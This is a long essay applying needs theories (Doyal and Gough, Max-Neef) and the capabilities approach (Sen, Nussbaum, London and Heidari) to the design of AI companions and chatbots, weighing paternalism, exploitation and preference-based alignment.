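### Doyal and Gough's argument from harm

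Len Doyal and Ian Gough's *A Theory of Human Need* (1991) uses Max-Neef's distinction between needs and satisfiers but derives its own list of needs by argument. It starts from the question of what anyone must have, whatever they want out of life.

Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, argues that all people have goals and achieve them by dealing successfully with other people. A person suffers serious harm when something fundamentally impairs their ability to pursue their goals or take part in the social life around them. Feeling anxious or unhappy doesn't count as serious harm in itself. To pursue any goal, a person has two basic needs: physical health, meaning a body that works well enough to act, and autonomy, meaning the ability to form aims and beliefs about how to achieve them. Survival alone is not enough, since someone in a deep coma on life support survives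 but can't do anything they value.

Doyal and Gough define autonomy as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on mental health, an understanding of one's own culture, and opportunities to do things that matter in that culture. They add a higher level, critical autonomy, which is the capacity to question the rules of one's culture, work with others to change them and, in extreme cases, leave.

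Autonomy in this sense differs slightly from autonomy in self-determination theory, which means acting willingly. A woman who is content at home, but whose family has never let her work, may act willingly and still lack opportunities. Gough regards the psychologists' findings as strong support for his own theory, and the overlap is large, but a developer who instructed a model to "support autonomy" would have to choose between the two meanings.

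Health and autonomy are too general to guide anyone for long. If the theory stopped at universal needs and variable satisfiers, Gough thinks, it would slide back into relativism, because nobody could say anything general about which satisfiers work. He and Doyal therefore look for properties that satisfiers must have in every culture. Cuisines differ, for example, but all of them have to provide enough calories, and every kind of house has to keep out the weather and disease-carrying pests. They call these properties "universal satisfier characteristics", or intermediate needs, and list eleven:

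| Mainly for physical health | Mainly for autonomy |
|---|---|
| Nutritious food and clean water | A secure childhood |
| Protective housing | Significant primary relationships |
| A safe place to work | Physical security |
| A safe physical environment | Economic security |
| Safe birth control and childbearing | Appropriate education |
| Appropriate health care | |

Gough explains in *Lists and thresholds* that the one test for getting onto this list is whether a candidate contributes to health or autonomy in every culture, regardless of its popularity. Sexual relationships fail because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. The test is clear, but critics think it produces too thin a list, and Kate Soper called the result "somewhat puritanical".

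### Argument and workshop

Participants in Max-Neef's workshops receive the list of nine needs and supply only the satisfiers. They aren't asked what they need, although the workshops are sometimes contrasted with the approach above on that basis.

Max-Neef and colleagues describe a typical workshop with fifty people over two days. Five groups of ten each get 36 numbered sticky notes, one for every box in the matrix, and write down what destroys people's chances of meeting each need in their society. They spend two hours on each column. In the evening, volunteers merge the five matrices into one, and the next morning nine new groups, one for each need, discuss which entry in each box matters most. If there is time, participants fill in a second matrix for the society they would like, without looking at the first, and then look for satisfiers that could lead from one to the other.

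This can change how people see a problem. In Bogotá in 1987, fifty senior university officials and academics produced a list that included aggressiveness, obedience, censorship and apathy. They concluded that Colombia's deeper problem was fear, not the violence an outsider would have named, and that a remedy for violence alone might make things worse. Researchers still use the method for more specific questions. Brand-Correa and Steinberger (2022), in *Max-Neef and sustainability*, describe adapted workshops in Colombia, Zambia and Nepal about the needs that energy services help to meet.

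Doyal and Gough's argument has the advantage that a critic can dispute a particular step, whereas *Human Scale Development* offers little besides its writers' common sense to persuade someone who doubts that idleness is a need. But the people in Bogotá could not have learned what they did about fear from an argument about the conditions of human action.

The two approaches can give very different pictures of the same country, as they did for Sweden. To find a realistic standard for need satisfaction, Doyal and Gough looked in international statistics for the best-performing country, which in the late 1980s was Sweden. A Max-Neef workshop on Swedish society from about the same time produced entries such as "fear of closeness", "avoid contact" and "isolation", and Max-Neef and colleagues took these to describe a society of lonely people. The workshop was a poor survey, since it asked socially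 concerned business people and activists only about what was wrong. Still, both pictures could be accurate, and a developer who relied on the statistics would have missed the loneliness that companion chatbots are supposed to relieve.

Doyal and Gough do not want experts alone to choose satisfiers either, so they propose a "dual strategy" that combines experts' knowledge with what people know from their own lives. Gough (2017), in *Recomposing consumption*, gives the example of planners who build housing estates far from jobs and shops, without public transport, and fill them with poor families. The future residents could have pointed out the problem.

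His best working example is the UK's Minimum Income Standard, which sets out what a household must have for an acceptable standard of living. The 2014 study used twelve groups of ordinary people, including pensioners, parents and working-age adults without children. A nutritionist helped them plan adequate diets, and a heating engineer specified how much energy a home needs. The groups generally decided that people could manage without a private car by using buses and taxis. In 2012, however, those discussing families with children had added a cheap second-hand car because public transport had declined. Parents wanted a bedroom for every child of school age. By 2014 all the groups, even the pensioners, counted a computer, internet access and a cheap mobile phone contract as necessities.

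This is a fairly good answer to the suspicion that a clever theorist can find a need behind any new want. The groups added the internet because people in Britain in 2014 could no longer take part in ordinary life without it.

### A common aim without uniform means

These theories are attractive to a company whose model talks to people all over the world because the company could write the needs into the model's specification once and let people in each place choose the satisfiers. A model that aimed to protect significant primary relationships could encourage one lonely user to go back to Friday prayers and another to rejoin a pub quiz team, without a rule about either. Pure preference satisfaction gives a developer no such common aim, because the system just does what each user likes. A detailed code of conduct does provide a common aim, but it also imposes the habits of whoever wrote it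 on users elsewhere.

To classify products by the five kinds of satisfier, developers would also have to consider how a product affects the needs it isn't meant to serve, which user ratings leave out. An AI companion may score very well on affection while the user's sleep and friendships get worse, and anyone filling in the other rows of the matrix would have to notice this harm.

Needs are also satiable, while engagement has no such limit. This difference matters a good deal for a product that can keep talking indefinitely. Gough argues that meeting an intermediate need further brings less and less extra health or autonomy, and beyond some point none. Doyal and Gough set the threshold there, at the smallest amount that gives the best achievable result. If company works like calories, a third hour of conversation at two in the morning is probably past that point, which is a reason for the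 system to suggest stopping.

The specification should also remain useful over time. In the British study, the household budgets for 2014 were remarkably similar to those for 2008, despite a financial crisis in between, and the groups could add internet access without anyone revising the theory of needs. Developers could likewise update their guidance about satisfiers as technology and customs change.

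### Who would classify the satisfiers?

The main difficulty with these theories, which Soper (1993) identifies in a review also called *A Theory of Human Need*, is that abstract claims about universal needs cause little controversy because they give little guidance. Cultural relativists can agree that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but they object when somebody specifies what that involves, and a policy has to include those specifics. Soper nonetheless prefers Doyal and Gough's project to relativism, because respect for cultural difference can easily become an excuse for ignoring other people's deprivation. Her point about specifics also applies to chatbots. Hardly anyone would object to a model that supports affection, but people would disagree once someone had to decide whether a given companion does so.

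Max-Neef's own tables illustrate this. Max-Neef and colleagues class charity as a pseudo-satisfier of subsistence and programmes that provide food and housing as singular satisfiers of the same need, although a hungry person gets a meal from either. They class the ballot as a singular satisfier of participation, "formal democracy" as a pseudo-satisfier, and direct democracy as synergic. These are political opinions, perhaps good ones, and other researchers would have sorted the same items differently. Pseudo-satisfiers are the hardest class to defend. Calling someone's satisfaction false requires a standard other than how they feel, but Max-Neef and colleagues also hold that people's experience of their needs is ultimately subjective.

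Doyal and Gough can supply that standard. On their theory, a good companion leaves its users healthier and better able to choose and act, so a checklist evaluation could settle much of the dispute about the all-hours listener. The critics are right that the hard choices have moved into the classification of satisfiers, but some of them, though not all, are easier to settle there. Suppose a housebound woman has talked to the same companion every day for three years and calls it her closest friend. The companion's classification depends on whether this is a significant primary relationship or a convincing substitute for one, which a sleep diary can't show.

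Someone would have to make these judgements. The developer has the best data but also the strongest incentive to judge in its own favour, because a company that depends on subscriptions might have to label its most popular design a pseudo-satisfier. Users know their own lives, but a pseudo-satisfier by definition gives them a false sense that a need is being met. Psychologists and doctors could help, though Gough warns that rule by experts brings uniformity and paternalism.

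In practice, the AI model would do much of the classifying, since nobody else is present late at night to judge whether a conversation is doing the user any good. Watkins and Human give a reason to limit that role. They note that an AI system that determines a patient's needs and their satisfiers has substantially more power than one that only offers options for medical care. By the same reasoning, an AI companion that noticed its user was sleeping badly could say so and suggest alternatives, but it should not decide on its own to limit their conversations.

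Citizen panels like those behind the Minimum Income Standard are the most promising candidates for setting the general rules. Current users, former users and their relatives could examine particular designs, with a sleep researcher in place of the heating engineer, and the developer would have to publish their verdicts and act on them. However, Gough reports that when researchers asked four of the British groups to agree on lower-carbon ways of living, participants had very little interest in eating less red meat and did not want anyone telling them what to consume. A panel of devoted users might defend a chatbot that listens at all hours just as firmly. A local panel can also fail people who don't fit in, such as a teenager in a strict religious town who asks a chatbot about leaving. Critical autonomy gives the system a reason to help her even if the panel would rather it didn't.

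If the panel and the experts disagreed, Doyal and Gough would allow compromise about satisfiers but not about the basic needs themselves. They give no procedure for reaching a compromise, and Gough admits that reconciling the two kinds of knowledge "remains to be tackled". He also concedes that the theory underplays Sen's distinction between what people do and what they have a real opportunity to do. That distinction would help answer the charge of paternalism. A system that used it could try to make sure that the lonely user has somebody to call, and let the user decide whether to call them.

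## The case for real opportunities: the capabilities approach

In the capabilities approach, how well people are doing depends on what they have a real opportunity to do, whether or not they do it. Suppose two men spend every evening of the winter talking to the same chatbot. One has friends who keep inviting him out but prefers to stay in, while the other hasn't had an invitation for a year. Under the capabilities approach, their situations are very different, even though their transcripts and ratings may look much the same and both would score low on a questionnaire about how often they see other people.

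The economist Amartya Sen introduced the capabilities approach in a 1979 lecture, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later listed ten opportunities that every society owes its citizens. Both were writing about governments and economic development. Researchers have since adapted this work to AI systems, in one case by building a formal model with conditions that a system has to meet.

### What resources and satisfaction leave out

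Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, asked what a society that cares about equality should equalise. His main example is a disabled man who gets less enjoyment than other people from any given income. Utilitarians want to maximise total satisfaction, so they would give each extra pound to whoever gets the most out of it. If the disabled man gets less out of it than his neighbour does, he ends up with a smaller income on top of his disability. The philosopher John Rawls instead judged how well off people are by their "primary goods", such as rights, income and the social bases of self-respect. The disabled man has the same goods as everyone else, so on this measure he gets no extra help.

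Someone who wanted everybody to be equally satisfied would give the disabled man more. But Sen supposes that the man is cheerful by nature, or religious, or easily delighted by rainbows, and is therefore as satisfied as anyone. He still can't get about, so if he has a claim to help, it can't depend on a lack of goods or satisfaction. Sen concludes that it depends on what he is unable to do. Sen's other examples of "basic capabilities" are getting enough to eat, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. He didn't think satisfaction was irrelevant, and he offered equality of capabilities as only a partial guide to what is right.

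AI developers mostly know who has access to a model and how users rate it. Access is a resource and ratings report satisfaction, the two kinds of information that Sen found inadequate. An accountant who loves her AI assistant but can no longer check a set of accounts without it would look fine on both. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) makes a related criticism of fairness research. It argues that this research often treats unfairness as a problem of allocating resources, which repeats the mistake Sen found in Rawls and harms disabled people in similar ways.

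*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) uses a bicycle to distinguish a commodity, its characteristics, the ability it gives a person, and the pleasure that may follow. A bicycle has the characteristic of providing transport, which can give its owner the ability to get about, and getting about may bring pleasure. Sen judges the standard of living by the ability. Owning a bicycle is not enough because the owner may be unable to ride, and pleasure depends on temperament as well as on the bicycle.

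In the capabilities approach, a functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or cycling to work. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) repeats the standard illustration, the difference between fasting and starving. Neither person is eating, so their functionings are alike, but the person who is fasting could eat. Similarly, a man who turns down invitations has an opportunity for company that a man who gets none lacks.

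The same resource, such as a bicycle, gives different people different capabilities. Ratti and Graves describe three kinds of "conversion factor" that explain why. Personal factors include strong legs and knowing how to ride. Social factors include norms against girls going out alone. Environmental factors make a bicycle more useful in the Netherlands than in a desert. Similarly, a subscription to an AI tutor will probably help a child with a quiet bedroom more than one who shares a phone with three brothers.

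The same capability can require different goods in different places, just as the same need can have different satisfiers. Sen cites Adam Smith, who observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. Sen adds that a British schoolchild of his own time might need a television to follow lessons, while a Tanzanian child would not.

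### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) argues that a life needs ten central capabilities to be worthy of human dignity. The table gives a shortened version of her list.

| Capability | What a person should be able to do or be |
|---|---|
| Life | Live for a normal human lifespan |
| Bodily health | Have good health, enough food and adequate shelter |
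| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, and have opportunities for sexual satisfaction and choice about having children |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think, imagine and create, with a decent education and freedom of expression and worship |
| Emotions | Love, grieve, and feel gratitude and justified anger, without fear stunting these feelings |
| Practical reason | Form an idea of what is good and think critically about how to live |
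| Affiliation | Live with other people and care about them, and have the respect due to an equal |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy leisure |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property, and look for work on the same terms as others |

Each capability has a threshold, a minimum level to which every citizen is entitled. A country that leaves some people below it is not fully just, however rich it is. Nussbaum thinks a society that neglects one capability to promote the others has failed its citizens, so excellent hospitals can't make up for a lack of free speech. She leaves each society to work out the details, and Ratti and Graves remark that it is unclear where her thresholds lie.

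Nussbaum wants governments to secure the capability and leave the functioning to the individual. The American Amish, for example, believe it is wrong to take part in politics. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. The distinction also lets her include things that a list of needs has to leave out. Doyal and Gough left sexual relationships off their list, but Nussbaum can include the opportunity for them, since someone content to be celibate loses nothing by having that opportunity.

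### The dispute over a fixed list

Sen has never supplied a list of capabilities to go with his theory. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) explains that people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or judging human rights, and that each purpose may call for a different selection. He wants people to choose and weigh the relevant capabilities through public discussion in each context. He compares a "fixed and final" list for every purpose to a mausoleum, because people could not revise it as they learned more about the importance of different capabilities.

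Nussbaum replies that freedom in general gives no guidance. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to breathe clean air. The freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is trivial, even if some riders would pay a lot for it. A husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty is an injustice. She reports that in a public discussion in 2001, Sen compared freedom to male strength, which is good in itself although men can use it to beat women. She wasn't satisfied, because some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust in themselves.

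She also argues that a public discussion can reach the wrong answer. If a country decides that girls don't need schooling, it is mistaken. The demands of Gandhi and Martin Luther King were justified long before most people accepted them.

Sen and Nussbaum disagree less than this suggests. Sen objects to a list that nobody can change, and Nussbaum has revised hers and expects to do so again. She keeps the items abstract so that, for instance, Germany and the United States can protect free speech differently, and she regards the list as a basis for persuading other countries, hardly ever for coercing them. They still disagree about whether a philosopher can justify a list before the people it applies to have discussed it.

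Researchers who apply the approach to AI are similarly divided. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the communities an AI project will affect should decide which capabilities it serves, and that researchers should treat community members as partners throughout. Others start from Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham would replace the list with a general measure of people's power.

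For a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, Nussbaum seems right to specify a minimum. There is no single community to consult, and an instruction to "expand people's freedom" would not settle whether a model should help a landlord find a pretext for evicting a tenant. Sen's approach is better above that minimum, where people can reasonably want different things. But a company would have less justification for using Nussbaum's list than she has for proposing it. She leaves citizens, legislatures and courts to debate the list and fill in the details, while a company that trained it into a model would fill them in itself.

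### A formal model of attainable lives

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a mathematical model of what an AI system does to one person's opportunities. Their model describes the person at a particular moment, and builds up the description in steps:

1. The person has **resources**, written *x*, such as money, housing and information. She can choose *x* from a set *X* of everything she could realistically get, which includes any AI system she could buy.
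2. She has **personal characteristics**, *c*, such as eyesight, strength and the ability to read.
3. She lives under **social conditions**, *s*, such as bus services, libraries and norms about who may go where. London and Heidari added these to Sen's own notation.
4. She picks a **pattern of use**, *f*, which is what she does with her resources. The result is a set of functionings, *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), or more simply a way of living.
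5. ***Q*** is the set of all the ways of living she could reach by some choice of *x* and *f*. She can't change *c* or *s* at the moment of choosing, though she might over several years.
6. A function *r* scores each way of living on the basic capabilities, and a **threshold vector**, *θ*, gives the minimum for each one. ***Q\**** contains only the ways of living in *Q* that reach every minimum: *Q\** = {*b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ*}.

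The thresholds are the same in every society, but they can vary with *c*, because a person with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of some capability.

London and Heidari's first condition is that an AI system must not empty *Q\**. If someone has at least one acceptable way of living before the system is introduced, she must still have one afterwards. The condition is deliberately weak, since it lets a system remove some of her acceptable options, perhaps in return for a benefit, as long as at least one is left.

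For example, suppose an older woman who lives alone can stay in and look after herself carefully, go to a club twice a week, or have friends round most nights until late. These options score (8,3), (5,6) and (4,9) for health and affiliation, and the threshold is 5 for each. Only the club reaches both thresholds, so *Q\** contains only (5,6).

Her son then installs a monitoring system. It detects falls and reminds her to take her tablets, which is good for her health. It also records visitors and sends him a report, so her friends stop coming and the club no longer feels private. Her options are now (9,3) and (8,4). The last row of the table shows what might have happened if he had bought her a wearable alarm that she presses herself.

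| Situation | Her options (health, affiliation) | Options in *Q\** |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (8,3), (5,6), (4,9) | (5,6) |
| Monitoring system | (9,3), (8,4) | None |
| Alarm she controls | (9,3), (6,6), (5,9) | (6,6), (5,9) |

The monitoring system fails the first condition because *Q\** is empty. She can no longer have adequate health and adequate company together. A developer who trained the system to improve health would still count this as a success, since the best health score available to her has gone up from 8 to 9. Adding the two scores together wouldn't reveal the problem either. If she had been going to the club, her total was 11, and both of her new options add up to 12.

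The condition can forbid the monitoring even if a woman cares only about her health and welcomes it, which seems odd for a theory about freedom. But the condition rules out the system only when the system closes off the alternative for good, or when her son won't let her switch it off. If she could switch it off, and her friends came back, her three old options would still be open to her and (5,6) would still be in *Q\**.

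### Respecting a person's own plans

The first condition protects a minimum but does not take into account what this particular woman wants. London and Heidari therefore add a function, *v*, that measures how well each way of living serves her goals. It represents her informed and considered values rather than her passing desires. It can score each goal separately, so nobody has to decide how much career success a friendship is worth. A life is "maximal" for her if no other available life is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

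Their second condition is that, for every one of her maximal lives, she must still have an option afterwards that is at least as good by her own values. Suppose she values company most. Her best life is the one with friends round until late, (4,9), which is below the threshold for health. Under the model, she may choose it because she was free to choose the club instead. Now suppose a different system locks the front door to visitors at nine to protect her sleep. She keeps (8,3) and (5,6), so the first condition is met, but the second is not, because neither option offers as much company as (4,9).

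London and Heidari count an interaction as assistance if it improves a person's basic capabilities, above all by lifting her over a threshold, or if it gives her a better way of pursuing her plans without taking away anything she values as much. The alarm she controls does both. They consider many other benefits trivial. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone to play music adds an option to *Q*, but for most people it changes nothing important.

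Locking the door at nine is paternalism, because the system acts on someone else's view of what is good for her. London and Heidari think paternalism towards a competent adult is occasionally justified, and they illustrate this with two friends talking on an underground platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. This is justified because four conditions are met: the friend knows where he wants to go, he is ignorant of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the tug on his arm is a small burden compared with the wrong journey. If any of these is missing, the interference is unjustified. A son who installs monitoring because he values his mother's safety, when she would rather have her privacy, fails the first condition because he is acting on his priorities instead of hers.

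These tests are quite restrictive for a chatbot. When the user wants to keep talking until morning, the chatbot nearly always has time to mention that it is two o'clock and that they have work the next day. Cutting the conversation off would therefore not be justified. The main exception is a limit the user asked for in advance. London and Heidari give the example of software that someone installs before going out drinking, which blocks their messages until they solve some simple maths problems. The lonely user could likewise ask the chatbot at lunchtime to stop at midnight.

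In the model, exploitation is also distinct from paternalism. It means steering someone towards an option for one's own material gain. A companion app that keeps users talking because its owner profits from the extra hours counts as exploitation, even if it never lies to them.

London and Heidari say they don't currently intend anyone to use software to automate compliance with the model. They mean it as a common vocabulary for ethicists and developers, and they expect ethical and technical difficulties in going beyond that. The example of the older woman suggests some of these difficulties, since somebody had to make up all the scores. They also warn that guesses about another person's considered values will often be wrong.

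Another limitation is that the model treats a person's values as fixed. This matters a good deal for AI companions, because a year of conversation with one might leave someone wanting fewer friends. Losing touch with people would then violate the second condition under her original values but satisfy it under her current ones, and the model doesn't specify which to use.

### Leaving the choice to the user

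The strongest argument for capabilities as a target is that they let an AI system attend to people's needs without taking over their lives. The system would protect what people can do and leave what they actually do up to them. Griffin's scholars could have their library instead of the exercise equipment, as long as they had somewhere to walk. London and Heidari describe a man who could take time off but works long hours because he finds his job fulfilling. An AI assistant that managed his diary would have no reason to block out his weekends, but there would be reason for concern about a colleague who works the same hours because she would otherwise lose her job.

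Under self-determination theory, an AI system would also protect choice, but only as one need to be weighed against two others. It would have less to weigh under the capabilities approach, because it would secure a minimum set of options and let the user decide above that minimum.

This only works if the options are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* distinguishes real freedoms, which have no obstacles in the way, from merely formal ones. If a companion app lets users leave at any time but pleads with them whenever they try, their freedom to leave is closer to the formal kind. A developer can't meet its responsibility by adding an exit button and pointing to the user's choice.

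Ratti and Graves apply a similar standard to AI tools in general. They consider a tool ethically questionable when it damages people's central capabilities. This can happen without any dramatic wrongdoing, because a tool affects which possibilities people notice and can reach. Drawing on earlier work by the philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken, they distinguish three ways technology can affect capabilities. Most obviously, it gives people new things to do. It can also change institutions, as telemedicine changes the relationship between doctors and patients. And it can change people's idea of what a capability is, as social media may have done with friendship. AI companions could plausibly have this last effect, because someone who gets used to a friend who always answers within seconds may start to think that this is what affiliation means.

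### Can anyone observe an opportunity?

The most common practical objection is that opportunities cannot be observed. A log of conversations shows what the two men did with their evenings, but not what else they could have done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* lists "information gaps" among the main criticisms of Sen. Lundgard notes that the public should ideally be able to understand and check a measure of justice, and resources have an advantage here because anybody can look up an income.

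Ratti and Graves sensibly reply that researchers can examine the conversion factors. Suppose a government makes school compulsory until eighteen. Researchers can't see a girl's opportunity to get an education, but they can find out how far away the school is and whether her neighbours disapprove of older girls attending. For the two men, they could ask whether each has friends or family nearby, can afford the bus, works nights and can manage the stairs. The answers don't prove that someone has an opportunity, but several unfavourable ones are good evidence that he doesn't.

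What people actually do can sometimes be evidence of their opportunities too. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Bondi and colleagues describe as inspired by the capabilities approach, uses figures for life expectancy, schooling and income. Hardly anyone chooses to die young, so a low life expectancy is a fairly safe sign that people lack the opportunity to live longer. Being alone is a much weaker sign that someone lacks opportunities for company, because plenty of people like being alone.

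Developers also have an easier task than governments in one respect, because they can find out whether their own product takes options away without knowing everything a user could do. They could test whether an AI companion discourages simulated users from accepting an invitation, or whether real users can cancel, delete their history and return to their old routines. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, distinguishes judging an AI system by an outside standard from building ethical commitments into its components. These tests are of the first sort, and developers can run them now. Training a model to maximise its users' capabilities would require a score for each person's unused opportunities, which nobody has.

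The chatbot could also ask. If the second man said he would like to see people but didn't know anyone, the chatbot would have learned most of what it needed to know. He might instead say he prefers to be alone. After a year without an invitation, that could be his considered view or an adaptive preference.

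## The case against any fixed list: preferences, agreed norms and general power

If a man says he would rather be alone, a chatbot that followed self-determination theory or Nussbaum's list would have a reason to check whether he is missing something, because both include ties with other people. Many philosophers, economists and AI researchers think a fixed list is the wrong place to start. Some would take the man's word for it, unless he has made a mistake he would want someone to correct. Others would look for standards of conduct that he and people quite unlike him could all accept. Two researchers would ignore what he wants and measure how many different things he could achieve if he wanted them.

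### Taking people at their word

Preferences are the usual target in AI alignment, often without much argument. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers in the field and found that most did not define human values and used preferences as a stand-in. But there is a good argument for preferences. Whoever writes a fixed list of needs knows only about people in general, while a person knows which of his friends exhaust him, what he does with a quiet evening and how he feels the next morning, and he has to live with the results.

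The economist Robert Sugden made a related complaint about Sen's idea of capability. Sen values people's freedom to choose what they have reason to want, and somebody has to decide what that is. According to *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011), Sugden feared that society or theorists would judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly, and he cited Nussbaum's work as evidence. He contrasted this with John Stuart Mill's view that people should be free to act on whatever desires they have. The complaint works against a narrow reading of Sen but has less force against a broad one. Nussbaum also follows Mill in letting people act on any desire that doesn't harm others, though both she and Sen recognise the danger.

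A list can also include things that a person doesn't care about. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which is mainly about what could be good for AI agents, describes the worry about this as fundamentally liberal. It seems overbearing to tell people that something is good for them when they are indifferent to it or even appalled by it. A choir would do the solitary man little good if he hated every rehearsal. Some defenders of lists accept that something can be good for a person who feels this way about it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, for instance, holds that developing one's capacities is good for a person whatever they feel about it.

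An AI system can follow a user's preferences without obeying every request. If a user asks for a painkiller that would react badly with another drug he takes, the system can warn him, because he wouldn't want the painkiller if he knew. Gabriel sees this as the attraction of informed preferences, which screen out many errors that come from missing information or poor reasoning and may be closer to what the person really wants. The user still chooses his own goals and the system only corrects how he pursues them, so it doesn't need a theory of the good life.

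It is hard to find out what anyone would want under conditions that never occur. Any pattern of behaviour fits many different sets of preferences. A man who stays in every night may enjoy solitude, dread company, or badly want to go out but keep failing to arrange it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that favouring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't solve this problem, or even rule out that people systematically act against their own preferences. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in rare situations such as emergencies.

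Guesses about informed preferences can justify as much interference as a list can. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* makes this criticism of "libertarian paternalism", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's proposal for correcting the irrational choices that behavioural economists study. The proposal appeals to preferences so idealised that no planner could work from them in practice, yet in principle they could justify intervening in a large range of cases. A chatbot trained to serve what the man would want after years of reflection could likewise override almost anything he actually said, whereas he could at least read a list and object to it.

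Information also wouldn't necessarily help someone who had decided to spend his life counting the blades of grass in a field, even though this harmed his health and relationships. Some philosophers would call this aim irrational, but Gabriel notes that they don't agree on which aims are rational.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system that serves them. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a system fitted to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Relying on informed preferences handles the easy cases. Someone who learns that a medicine doesn't work will stop wanting it, and the new preference is better than the old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many other changes aren't improvements in this sense. A person may take up an art form in order to come to love it, drift away from old interests, or adapt to oppressive or addictive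 surroundings.

If the man comes to prefer solitude after a year with a companion app, he may be no better informed. The developer then has to separate legitimate changes in preference from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how. One way would be to ask whether the change has left him worse off in health, sleep or company, but that test requires a list of needs.

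When a system affects many people, defenders of preferences can appeal to a theorem. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that everyone, including the decision-maker, obeys the standard axioms of rational choice under risk. He also assumed that the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody else does. It follows that the decision-maker must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

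*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should give each the same chance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions. People often can't rank two options at all, such as a life in music and a life in medicine. Comparing the strength of different people's preferences also requires a moral judgement that the theorem doesn't supply.

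### Standards for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep collecting preferences but stop treating them as the target. They point out that the people who compare a model's answers during training seldom report what they want. Instead, they judge which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, as the developer has asked them to. Developers are therefore already teaching models to meet standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want them to do so openly and to choose standards that suit each system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

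On this view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard because the options can't be compared, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It may put someone's values ahead of their immediate request, and it leaves room for those values to change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and might refuse a request to harm them.

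This ideal fits a tax assistant better than a companion, because people have long experience of what good secretaries and advisers do, but very little of what a software companion should do. The lonely user's chatbot could stay neutral about whether the user goes to bed, as an adviser might, or nag the user to go, as a friend might.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, because adding up preferences can give the wrong answer. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories, but the copyright holders have a reasonable objection, and a fair procedure might give them a veto. When people disagree about whether an output is harmful, developers might give priority to those it would affect most directly.

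Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea of one powerful system that satisfies humanity's combined preferences. They think the calculation would be intractable, that nobody able to build the system would have an incentive to, and that the system would concentrate immense power. They prefer many systems, each with its own agreed norms.

Gabriel looks for agreement for a similar reason. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Following Rawls, he asks what principles free and equal people could accept for AI in particular, perhaps for different reasons.

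Human rights are one possible source of agreed norms, since people support them on religious, contractual and practical grounds. Rights against violence and interference have the widest support, but they leave most of a chatbot's choices open. Rights to food, shelter, health care and education would give developers more guidance, but fewer people accept them. These rights also closely resemble part of Doyal and Gough's list of needs, so agreement on rights seems to become useful at about the point where it amounts to agreement on a list of needs.

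Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. He expects them to insist on safety and to forbid actions that benefit nobody. He thinks they might also want opportunities for human control and some priority for the worst off. Developers could instead combine people's actual views by a vote or a formula. But economists have proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking violates at least one mild condition of reasonableness.

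### How much people agree on

The main test for this approach is whether people agree on enough to guide a system. Jobin and colleagues, whose work Gabriel discusses, compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. They also found substantial differences in what people took these principles to mean and how they would apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had little part in the debate.

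Ordinary users seem to agree even less. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them to instruct an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49 per cent, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for sources, others for expert opinion, and others for unpopular views. People disagreed outright about how human-like a model should be, which is one of the main questions a standard for companions would have to settle.

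The survey probably exaggerates the disagreement. The answers averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still want it. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and two people who classified the same answers agreed only moderately. Many respondents distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A negotiated standard could include that distinction, which would remove some apparent conflicts.

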